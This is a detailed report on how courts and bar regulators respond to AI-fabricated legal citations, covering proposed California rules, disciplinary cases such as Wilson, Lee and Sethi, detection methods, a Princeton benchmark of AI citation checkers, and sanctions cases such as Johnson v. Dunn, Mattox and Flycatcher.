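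Some of this guidance is much longer than the ABA's. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 96 pages long and includes a separate guideline on using AI to record, transcribe and summarize conversations. The association's delegates approved the guidelines on October 31, 2026. The association, like the ABA, is a voluntary body, and New York's courts handle discipline.

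The ABA touched on AI again in July 2025, in Formal Opinion 517 on jury selection. Under the opinion, a lawyer who should know that her reasons for striking jurors are discriminatory cannot excuse the strikes by saying that software recommended them. The opinion supplements Formal Opinion 512 on this narrow point. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reported that in August 2026 a New York City Bar committee called for a national AI framework in the Model Rules. Even if the ABA agreed, each state would still have to adopt the change.

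### California's proposed duty to verify citations

The State Bar of California, unlike the ABA, regulates lawyers and can bring charges against them. In August 2025 the state's supreme court directed it to consider adding principles from its AI guidance to the conduct rules. The court also asked about agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks without a person prompting each step.

A State Bar committee responded by proposing changes to the comments on six rules. The comment on candor in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would state that a lawyer's duty of candor includes verifying, before submission to a tribunal, that cited authorities exist, are accurate, and are not "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context." This would apply to authorities from AI "or other technological tools"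 as well as those the lawyer found herself. The committee said it acted because fake, outdated and incomplete authorities kept appearing in court filings, even though the existing rules already covered new technology.

Like the Tenth Circuit's certificate, this duty would require somebody to read the cited cases. But it would appear in a comment to rule 3.3, and under California's rules, comments are guidance and cannot be the basis for discipline. The rule itself already forbids lawyers to knowingly misquote authority, as LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) points out. A lawyer who files a chatbot's fake case, believing it to be real, would be ignoring the comment but not violating that ban.

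The State Bar might then have to charge her under the competence rule, which in California covers intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated failures but excludes a single act of ordinary carelessness. It could argue that citing a case from a chatbot in a filing without reading it is reckless now that the risk is well known. The comment would support that argument, because she would struggle to claim that nobody had told her to check.

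*California’s Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, concludes that the comments create no new duties and should not surprise careful lawyers. This is a reason to doubt that the comments would change much.

Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment*, argued that the discussion had moved beyond hallucinated citations. He wanted the State Bar to turn its guidance on agentic AI into a standard that regulators could administer. This criticism is fair because a lawyer can check a citation before she files a brief, but if an AI agent has already emailed a settlement offer to the other side, it is too late to check its output. She needs limits on what the agent can do without her approval.

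The committee did not change the candor comment after the first round of feedback, but it loosened other comments. In the first version, from March 2026, the State Bar of California told lawyers to independently review and verify "any output" of technology they used. In June the committee replaced this with a duty to exercise professional judgment about inputs and outputs. It also added a duty to verify authorities cited to clients and other parties, so a demand letter citing a fake case would be covered even if nobody sued.

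The committee also weakened its proposal on telling clients about AI use. In March it proposed requiring lawyers to inform clients when AI use posed a significant risk or materially affected matters such as cost. The June version asks lawyers to evaluate what they need to communicate, considering factors such as the client's sophistication and how new the technology is. For confidentiality, the committee raised the threshold from a "material" risk of misuse to a "substantial" one.

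None of these changes is in force. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page shows another comment period on the AI amendments, open until January 12, 2027, so the wording could change again. The state supreme court would have to approve the final version.

Legislators have moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, before the comment period closes. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports that the law bars lawyers from filing papers with citations they have not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. The statute also requires lawyers to keep confidential information out of generative AI systems, which the firm thinks may rule out some consumer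 chatbots.

The statute deals with the careless lawyer more directly than the candor comment does, because a violation depends on whether she verified the citation, not on whether she knew it was false. It may also create extra work in large cases, where the lawyer who files the brief may have to recheck 80 citations that an associate has already checked carefully. Grossman made the same complaint about Judge Martínez-Olguín's order in the same state.

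### From a judge's referral to a disciplinary case

A fine for fake citations does not by itself take away a lawyer's license, but the judge can send the order to the body that investigates lawyers, which decides whether to pursue it. Opponents, clients and employers can also complain to that body. In November 2026, the Justice Department's internal ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their AI use, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026).

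Procedures vary, but investigators typically ask the lawyer to respond and then decide whether to dismiss the complaint or bring formal charges. If they bring charges, a panel hears evidence and recommends an outcome, and in most states the highest court makes the final decision. The judge's order is often the main evidence, but the investigators still have to show that the lawyer broke a conduct rule, which may require a different state of mind from the rule the judge applied.

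A court can suspend a lawyer before the disciplinary process is over. On March 20, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court referred Greg Lake, an Omaha lawyer, to the state's Counsel for Discipline over a brief in a divorce case (Nebraska Public Media, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline*, 2026). News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reported errors in 57 of the brief's 63 citations. Lake denied using AI. By mid-April the chief justice had suspended him "until further notice," according to local television reports collected by Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The suspension did not settle the disciplinary case.

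### Three completed cases

Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, sued the city on behalf of a client in state court in 2024, and the case moved to federal court. In 2025 she cited four nonexistent cases in a brief opposing the city's request to dismiss the lawsuit. The judge told her to produce the cases, and she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). At a contempt hearing she offered three other cases instead, some with similar names. She did not admit that she had drafted the brief with AI until the judge asked her directly.

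In October 2025 the judge fined Wilson $7,500 and ordered her to send the order to the Cleveland bar association, which in Ohio can prosecute disciplinary cases. The association filed a complaint that year covering five client matters. Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct heard the case in March 2026 and found that Wilson had asserted a claim the law did not support and had knowingly disobeyed the court. The board recommended an indefinite suspension, according to Court News Ohio's *Board of Professional Conduct Files Disciplinary Case Reports and Recommendations*, and the state supreme court imposed one on November 24, 2026. The fake cases were only part of the reason, because a couple she had represented in a roofing dispute had also won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

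Mary Hyun-Sook Lee, a Toronto lawyer, is a better example of discipline for AI misconduct alone. She filed a factum in an estate case that contained only nonexistent or irrelevant authorities from ChatGPT, then told the court she had not used it. The Law Society of Ontario told her in summer 2025 that it was investigating. On July 16, 2026, the Law Society Tribunal suspended her for six months and ordered her to pay the society C$10,000 (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*). It found that she had failed to serve her client, deliberately misled a court, and failed to act with honour and integrity. She had no disciplinary record in 30 years of practice (Mach, 2026, *‘Out of character’*).

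Tom Macintosh Zheng, a co-founder of Courtready, warned against concluding that misusing AI now means a six-month suspension, because Lee's dishonesty may have strongly influenced the penalty.

Mike Singh Sethi, an immigration lawyer, lost the right to practice before several bodies because of one brief. On June 3, 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended him for six months for submitting AI hallucinations and making false statements about his use of AI. Other bodies can impose reciprocal discipline, relying on the first finding instead of starting again. The Board of Immigration Appeals suspended him temporarily on July 1 and issued its final decision, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), on September 15. Sethi argued that disclosure or verification requirements could address any risk he posed, but the Board barred him for six months from practicing before it, the immigration courts and the Department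 of Homeland Security. The decision makes sense, because a certificate offers little protection when a court has found that the lawyer lied about his use of AI.

All three lawyers misled a court about their citations or their use of AI, so their cases are weak evidence of how a bar would treat a lawyer who was careless once and admitted it immediately. Amarsingh's case, which went to Maryland's regulators, would be a better test because Amarsingh was candid with the Tenth Circuit.

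In July 2026 a California State Bar judge declined to send a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent AI-generated cases to an alternative discipline program, and doubted that there could be grounds for doing so, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

### What a ruling in one case can miss

Disciplinary investigators can look at a lawyer's whole practice, while a judge deciding whether to penalize someone for a brief looks mainly at that brief and the people who signed it. In Wilson's case, investigators found four other client matters. They also found that after the federal judge had finished dealing with her, she paid nothing toward the fine and did not send the order to the state court.

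Bar investigators can also pursue supervisors. Suppose a partner runs a small firm with no AI policy, and an untrained new associate files a brief with two invented cases and signs it alone. The judge fines her and, under Rule 11, probably the firm. But the partner never saw the brief, so the judge may have no reason to examine what the partner did. Under the supervision rules, investigators can ask whether the partner had made reasonable efforts to prevent this, such as adopting a policy or having someone check new lawyers' citations. If not, they can charge the partner personally. They could also ask whether the firm billed the client for research that nobody did, or put the client's documents into a public chatbot.

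Responsibility for AI errors can be hard to divide among the lawyers on a case. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but penalized only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A fine might have been excessive for one late brief, but if he regularly signed briefs that arrived too late to check, a bar would be better placed than any one judge to notice the pattern.

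Bars depend on somebody reporting the problem, and judges do not always do so. Wang decided against referring Kachouroff after his second sanction because Kachouroff said he was giving up trial work. Bars also have no power over people who represent themselves, and these people account for most of the entries in Matthew Lee's British collection. Courts have to rely on their own rules and penalties for those litigants.

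## How false citations and undisclosed AI use are found

Undisclosed AI use is much harder to find than a false citation. Anyone with a legal database can look up a cited case, but courts can rarely tell from a paragraph whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

### Why courts cannot simply test for AI

Software that detects AI writing gives inconsistent results on legal text. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tested one detector on 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. The detector flagged between 10% and 98% of them, depending on its settings. Lawyers use a narrower vocabulary than most writers and repeat standard passages, so their writing contains fewer features that a detector can use.

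Detectors are more useful for estimating how common AI text is across many filings. The Stanford team calibrated its detectors on filings with known hallucinations and on filings from before ChatGPT, then found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints it examined. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in federal court and set a threshold using older complaints. Excluding complaints on standard forms, 13.9% of the newer ones showed signs of AI above that threshold. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share flagged for AI text rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. None of these estimates can prove that a particular filer used AI, because a detector that is right on average still flags some human writing.

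An accuracy certification avoids this problem. If a lawyer represents under Florida's rule that her authorities exist, her opponent can check this by searching for them. Texas has proposed a similar representation covering citations, quotations and holdings, according to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?* Proving that a lawyer broke a disclosure rule like the Northern District of Texas's would usually require her admission or her records.

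Undisclosed use therefore tends to come to light only after someone finds a false citation. In April 2026 a federal judge in Texas questioned Laud Essandoh, who was suing Capital One, about inaccuracies in his part of a joint report. He admitted that they came from generative AI, according to the judge's order, FindLaw's *Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The defendants in *Ader v. Ader* likewise admitted using AI only after their opponent found false citations.

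### Four checks on one citation

Liu and colleagues use *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), to show the parts of a citation. To check it, a reader first looks up page 762 of volume 997. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) describes a tool that does this in CourtListener, the nonprofit's free database. A case may be real even if the tool doesn't find it. Liu and colleagues collected 323 appeal briefs from before ChatGPT, which contained 27,949 citations. CourtListener lacked about 10% of these, mostly ones that used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* page explains that small typing errors are common, but that if a search finds no trace of a case, AI may have invented it.

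Next, the reader checks that the name, court and year match the case found at that citation, because a citation number can be real but belong to a different case. In one example from Liu and colleagues, 995 F.2d 348 is cited as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but it is the citation for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*.

The third check is to look for each quotation on the cited page. In a Colorado case, a plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on judges' power to "sanction bad-faith litigation conduct," but the quotation was not in the decision. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a reader without a subscription may find the words but be unable to confirm the page.

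Finally, the reader has to decide whether the case supports the claim. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania defamation case for a rule about identifying the defamatory words, but the case did not discuss that rule. The reader should also check whether a later court has overruled the decision, but CourtListener does not have that information.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the first two checks need only a database lookup, but the others need the opinion itself. A search for nonexistent cases would therefore miss much of the problem. Of the 2,203 court matters Demir counts in Charlotin's database, 933 involve a real authority cited for something it does not support. According to Calvert (2026) in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem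 now often takes the form of "false quotes" or misstatements of law.

### Who does the checking

Opposing lawyers often find the errors, because they have to read the brief anyway and exposing a false citation helps their client. On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented the other side, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, Legal Cheek reported.

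On April 18 Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, apologized for AI-generated errors in a letter to Chief Judge Martin Glenn of the Manhattan bankruptcy court (Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). The firm already had extensive safeguards, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026). It required two training modules and instructed lawyers in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything." Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy, and that a separate review of the citations had missed the errors. He attached a list of about 40 corrections to the motion and related papers, some of which fixed ordinary human mistakes. He had also called Boies Schiller to thank its lawyers and apologize, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The firm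 then rechecked everything it had filed in the case and found no other errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

Opponents sometimes recover the cost of this work. In New York, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). But some opponents do not check citations, or do not report what they find. The ABA Journal described an appeals judge who criticized a lawyer for not telling the court about the other side's fictitious cases. Associate Judge Moore similarly criticized the minister's lawyers in *Hussein*.

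Judges and their clerks also find errors in their own reading, which matters most when nobody opposes a motion. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Law360 that her clerks sometimes found that a lawyer had misstated the contents of a cited deposition. In the Delaware case where the local counsel was not fined, the court itself discovered the invented authorities, Law360 reported.

Court staff also introduce errors. In 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew decisions after litigants pointed out mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. The mistakes included misquoting state law, referring to people who were not in the case, and attributing invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

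Both judges explained themselves in letters that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) excerpted. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile information from the docket, and that the court had published the draft before anyone checked it. Neals blamed an intern, who had broken the chambers' policy and a law school's ban on using AI in internships. Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached to the final version.

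### What courts ask for once they are suspicious

A judge who cannot find a cited case usually starts by asking the filer for a copy. If the filer cannot produce one, the judge has strong evidence of a breach, even without knowing whether the filer used AI. Judges may also order a written explanation. In *Cruz v. United States*, a federal court in California ordered one in December 2025 after the plaintiffs filed a late paper citing a nonexistent case and blamed a calendaring error and outside counsel. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) reports that the case ended the next month without further mention of the order.

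Other judges have sought more evidence. Judge Castel questioned Schwartz at a hearing, Judge Wang obtained drafts and emails in *Coomer*, and the Tenth Circuit demanded Moore's prompts and outputs. Such evidence can show whether a filer was careless or dishonest, which matters most when the judge has to find bad faith.

But prompts can also reveal client confidences and a lawyer's legal strategy. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice, and work-product protection is strongest for the lawyer's own thinking. Suppose a lawyer types, "Our client admits he saw the wet floor before he fell. Find cases where the store still had to pay." If ChatGPT invents a case and the judge orders the lawyer to file the whole conversation publicly, the store learns about the admission, and the lawyer's mistake harms the client.

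The judge could ask only for the prompts that produced the false citations, let the lawyer black out the client's information, and read the prompts privately before deciding whether the store may see any of them. Moore had no lawyer, so attorney-client privilege would not have covered her prompts. But the Colorado magistrate judge's view that self-represented litigants have work-product protection might have helped her. Judge Kang's record-keeping requirement makes it more likely that prompts will still exist when a judge asks for them, but it does not determine who may read them.

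A judge often doesn't need the prompts. In *Lewis*, Wang sanctioned Green without deciding whether AI had produced the four nonexistent cases.

### The Princeton test of automated checking

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested whether AI could check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and put errors into half of them. They changed citation numbers, swapped case names, moved page references, replaced a word or two in quotations with synonyms, and altered descriptions of what cases decided. They also added 300 AI-written descriptions of cases, checked them by hand against Westlaw, and found that only 42 of them were correct. The dataset contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with errors.

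The researchers tested whether systems could pick out the passages that contained errors in 390 of the 1,300 entries. Five models ran in the researchers' own software, which gave them up to 30 steps per excerpt to look up citations in CourtListener, read opinions and search the web. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the model Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web. The table gives the results for the two strongest systems.

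| Result | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citations caught | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched names and numbers caught | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page references caught | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotations caught | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed cases caught | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors caught | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Flagged passages that contained an error | 40.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 missed fewer errors, but nearly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Without the search tools, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors. Both systems did badly on page references, largely because the opinions they could reach often lacked page numbers. GPT-5 also found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs, so some of its apparent false alarms were correct, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

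Some of the false alarms were real citations that were missing from CourtListener. The test included 132 such citations. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them, Claude Code about 11%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, 66%. The stronger systems were more likely to look elsewhere before deciding that a case was fake.

The perfect scores on nonexistent citations may overstate how well the models detect them. The researchers invented the names of the law reports in those citations, and a fake law report is easier to spot than an invented case in a real series. The makers of both models have since released newer ones, which may do better.

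The researchers reported the number of steps used, not the cost in dollars. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. In October 2026 Demir published prices for a narrower task, in which models read a passage citing a case and chose from a list what the case had decided. None of the models cost more than 66 cents per 1,000 questions, but they did not have to find or read an opinion. When Demir removed the right answer, ordinary language models still picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time, even though they could answer "none of these." A checker that made this error would tell a clerk that a case supports a claim when it does not.

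### Screening 1,000 briefs

Suppose a court screens 1,000 briefs with 30 citations each, and 20 of the briefs each contain three invented cases. That makes 60 invented cases among 30,000 citations. If CourtListener lacks 10% of the real citations, as in the Princeton sample, searches for about 3,000 real citations will find nothing.

At the benchmark's rates, GPT-5 would catch all 60 invented cases and wrongly flag about 750 real citations, so roughly one flag in 13 or 14 would be right. Claude Code would catch 56 and wrongly flag about 330, so one flag in seven would be right. At five minutes per flag, a clerk would spend about 68 hours checking GPT-5's flags or 32 checking Claude Code's. Looking up every citation at the same speed would take 2,500 hours.

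The false alarms would affect many honest filers. If every brief had three citations missing from CourtListener and the false alarms fell at random, GPT-5 would flag at least one real citation in 58% of briefs with no fake citations, and Claude Code would do so in 29%. Screening could save a clerk a lot of work, but the court should not reject a brief or demand an explanation until a person has looked up the flagged case.

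These figures cover only whether a case exists. If the briefs also contained 60 misdescribed cases, GPT-5 would catch about 50 and Claude Code about 40. Liu and colleagues did not measure false alarms separately for each kind of error, so it is hard to estimate how many accurate descriptions the clerk would have to reread. They also tested only short excerpts. A full brief may be harder to check, and the longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

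*From Process to Evidence* describes citation checking as a defined task that software can do adequately. That seems right for detecting citations to nonexistent cases, provided a person confirms the result, but too optimistic for deciding what a case means.

No court appears to have announced that it routinely screens the citations in every filing. In their article on verifying citations, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explore screening at or before filing. They point to AI tools that Stanford and Los Angeles County introduced to find defects in default judgments, which courts enter against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. Finding those defects is a different task from screening citations.

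### Links and case folders

Two proposals would make filers do more of this work before a judge sees the brief. The first, in National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), would require every citation to have a working link to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would be unable to find it. New York's Commercial Division has let judges require such links since 2020, so the idea is practical.

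A link proves little unless somebody compares the linked page with the citation. The fake *Varghese* citation in *Mata* used the number of a different, real case, so a careless lawyer could have linked to that case without noticing that the names didn't match. Readers without a Westlaw subscription may not be able to open links to it. Requiring links would still save opponents and clerks time, and lawyers who already read their cases online would have little extra work.

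The second proposal, in National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026), would require lawyers to file a folder containing a copy of every cited case. The court's filing software would compare the folder with the brief's table of authorities and reject the brief if any listed case was missing. Under disclosure rules, a court can discover a breach only after the document is on file.

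Schwartz and LoDuca filed what purported to be copies or excerpts of eight decisions, which undercuts the article's argument that an invented case "cannot be produced" because it has no text. To catch such documents, the software would have to compare each one with an official copy, not just match names. A folder of thirty 15-page cases would also add 450 pages to one brief, though a lawyer could save each case as she read it.

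The folder has an advantage over links because it gives the reader the full text. Software could search that text for each quotation without a commercial database. Liu and colleagues found that about 20% of the opinions their systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so copies with official page numbers could also improve automated checking.

Neither proposal would do much about people without lawyers. The link rule exempts them unless a judge orders otherwise, and the folder proposal refers to attorneys. Extending either rule to them would be hardest on those who cannot pay for a database, particularly when the case they need is not on CourtListener. The burden would be smaller in Canada, where CanLII provides most court decisions free.

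Real cases that a lawyer has misdescribed would pass both tests. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware business dispute, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants had to write to the court again. Links and copies would have made those descriptions easier to check, but somebody would still have had to read the cases.

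## What courts do to those who break the rules

Judges can punish a false citation under several powers. Each requires a different degree of fault, so whether a merely careless lawyer faces any penalty can depend on which power the judge uses.

### The powers and the fault each requires

Rule 11 has the lowest threshold, since a lawyer can break it even if she believes everything she signs. But as *Mata* showed, some appeals courts set a higher threshold when the judge, rather than the opposing party, starts the sanctions proceedings.

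A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a judge order lawyers who multiply proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously" to personally pay the extra costs and attorney's fees they caused. Courts also have inherent power, which is authority that doesn't depend on any statute or rule. It covers almost any abuse and allows the harshest penalties, including dismissal, but the judge must find bad faith or something very close to it.

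Judges can also punish people for disobeying an order, such as one to produce copies of the cited cases. The judge then only has to decide whether the person obeyed, not how a fake case got into the brief.

| Power | What the judge must find | Is carelessness enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on the opponent's motion | No reasonable inquiry before signing | Yes, unless the filer withdraws the paper within 21 days |
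| Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Bad faith in New York, conduct "akin to contempt" in Alabama, no reasonable inquiry in recent Colorado and Oklahoma rulings | Depends on the court |
| § 1927 | The lawyer multiplied the proceedings unreasonably and vexatiously | No, though some courts accept recklessness |
| Inherent power | Bad faith or its equivalent | No |
| Breach of an order | The person knew of a clear order and did not obey it | Sometimes, because civil contempt does not require intent |

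Suppose a lawyer in a hurry cites three cases from a chatbot in a motion to dismiss without reading them, and admits it as soon as the judge asks. A judge in Denver can fine her under Rule 11, but a judge in Manhattan would first have to find that she acted in bad faith. Rule 11 would not apply in either city if she had cited the cases in a discovery motion.

### Johnson v. Dunn: removal from the case

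Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, faced that last problem in 2025. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prison system. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes how Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added five false citations to a colleague's drafts of two discovery motions. The colleague, William Cranford, checked the additions only for grammar and typing errors before he signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led their group, let his name go on both without checking the citations.

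Johnson's lawyers spotted the errors. Three days after Manasco demanded an explanation, the Butler Snow lawyers admitted that ChatGPT had invented the citations.

Judge Manasco found that Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions and that the discovery rules gave her no way to punish false statements of law in them. Alabama's candor rule forbids only knowing falsehoods. So she turned to her inherent power, and found that all three lawyers' conduct was "tantamount to bad faith."

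The finding is easy to accept for Reeves, because his firm had required written permission and full checking for AI research since June 2023, but harder to accept for Cranford, who did not know about the AI and had trusted his supervisor. Manasco wrote that in any other kind of motion, his conduct would have been "a textbook Rule 11 violation." Rule 11 did not cover this kind of motion, which may have pushed her to treat serious carelessness as nearly bad faith.

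On July 23, 2025, she publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She imposed no fine, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred such conduct, there would be fewer earlier cases to cite. A fine would also have meant little to lawyers whose client was keeping them on. The state attorney general's office had told her that Lunsford was still its "counsel of choice."

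Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and gave the lawyers no credit for it. She did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers early and paid for an outside review of their other filings, or Dunn, who had known nothing about the citations. She paused the case for 30 days so that new lawyers could prepare.

### Mattox: eleven filings and modest fines

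Three months later, Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma was much more lenient about far more errors. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research, LLC* (2025), he counted 28 false or misleading citations across eleven filings, including 14 to cases that did not exist. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Harrison Howie, had used ChatGPT to make his writing "more persuasive" and had not noticed that it changed his citations. When the defense reported that it could not find several cases, Howie asked to amend his filings to correct "clerical and formatting errors." He admitted using ChatGPT only when Robertson questioned him at a hearing.

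Robertson set out three questions for such cases: whether the lawyers checked every authority, whether they promptly admitted and corrected the errors, and whether senior and associated lawyers supervised the work. He found against the plaintiffs' lawyers on all three. He fined Howie $3,000, the lawyer who referred the case to Howie $2,000, and a supervising partner $1,000. He also ordered Howie's firm and the partner's firm to split $23,495.90 in defense fees and costs. Robertson struck all eleven filings and gave the plaintiffs 60 days to replace them.

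The judge had considered fining Howie $10,000 to $15,000 but reduced the amount because the lawyers were sorry. He wrote that none of them had "denied, deflected, or excused" the errors, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that the word "clerical" had misled the court. He let Howie stay on the case, whereas the Alabama lawyers were removed from theirs even though they had admitted to five false citations within days.

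The fee award shows another reason why it matters which power a judge uses. Robertson based the award on Rule 11, but that rule lets a judge award an opponent's fees only when the opponent has moved for sanctions, and Robertson had started the proceedings himself. Section 1927 has no such limit and would have been a firmer basis.

### Flycatcher: the client loses the case

Steven Feldman defended a company called Affable Avenue in a New York trademark case. Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that 14 of the 60 cases cited in Feldman's June 2025 brief did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, gave Feldman a list of the errors and time to tell the judge. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check his next draft and falsely claimed to have told the court already.

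Judge Katherine Polk Failla issued an order to show cause. In his response, Feldman compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient library of Ashurbanipal. He also presented a sentence from a law firm's article about *Mata* as a quotation from *Mata*. Before his hearing, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case. He testified that he had run the first brief through three rounds of AI review and conceded that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

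On February 5, 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, which means it lost without a trial and only damages remain to be decided. She weighed five factors, all of which counted against Feldman: bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to repeat them.

Relying on Feldman's bad faith and on § 1927, she also allowed MacMull to claim his fees. In October she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000. Law360 reported that he had given the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly.

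### Couvrette and the largest total

The largest US sanctions total on record as of October 12, 2026, was $110,204.38, according to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which drew on Charlotin's database. The case was *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. A lawyer named Brigandi filed three briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. He then deleted them but left the legal claims they were meant to support, which Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called a "coverup." Clarke dismissed the claims Brigandi's client had brought and, according to ABA Journal, called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume."

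Of the total, $15,500 was a penalty, for which Clarke charged $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each fake quotation. The other $94,704.38 covered the opponents' costs and attorney's fees. Clarke's March 2026 order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, supports that figure because it made another lawyer pay 15% of the costs and fees, or $14,205.66.

Totals like this partly reflect what the opponents' lawyers charged. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court imposed a nearly as large penalty of $15,000 on each of two lawyers, and ordered them to pay the other side's full fees on appeal and double costs. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. An expert called that the highest figure in the country, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

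### When local counsel did not write the brief

Lawyers from other states usually need a local lawyer to join them in a case. In November 2026, a Delaware magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute, Law360 reported.

Other local counsel have fared worse. In *Couvrette*, local counsel had to pay 15% of the fees. Clarke faulted him for not participating meaningfully, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). In *Mattox*, Gary Buckles had joined the case "as a favor" and never read the filings. Robertson reprimanded him and barred him from sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for a year. In June 2026, a Mississippi judge removed two local lawyers from a case and fined them $1,000 each.

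The Delaware lawyer's lack of time may explain the difference, since Buckles had been on the case for about a year before the first bad filing. But a lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it can ask for an extension or refuse to sign. If receiving a draft late were enough to avoid a penalty, out-of-state lawyers would have less reason to send their drafts early.

### What raises or lowers the penalty

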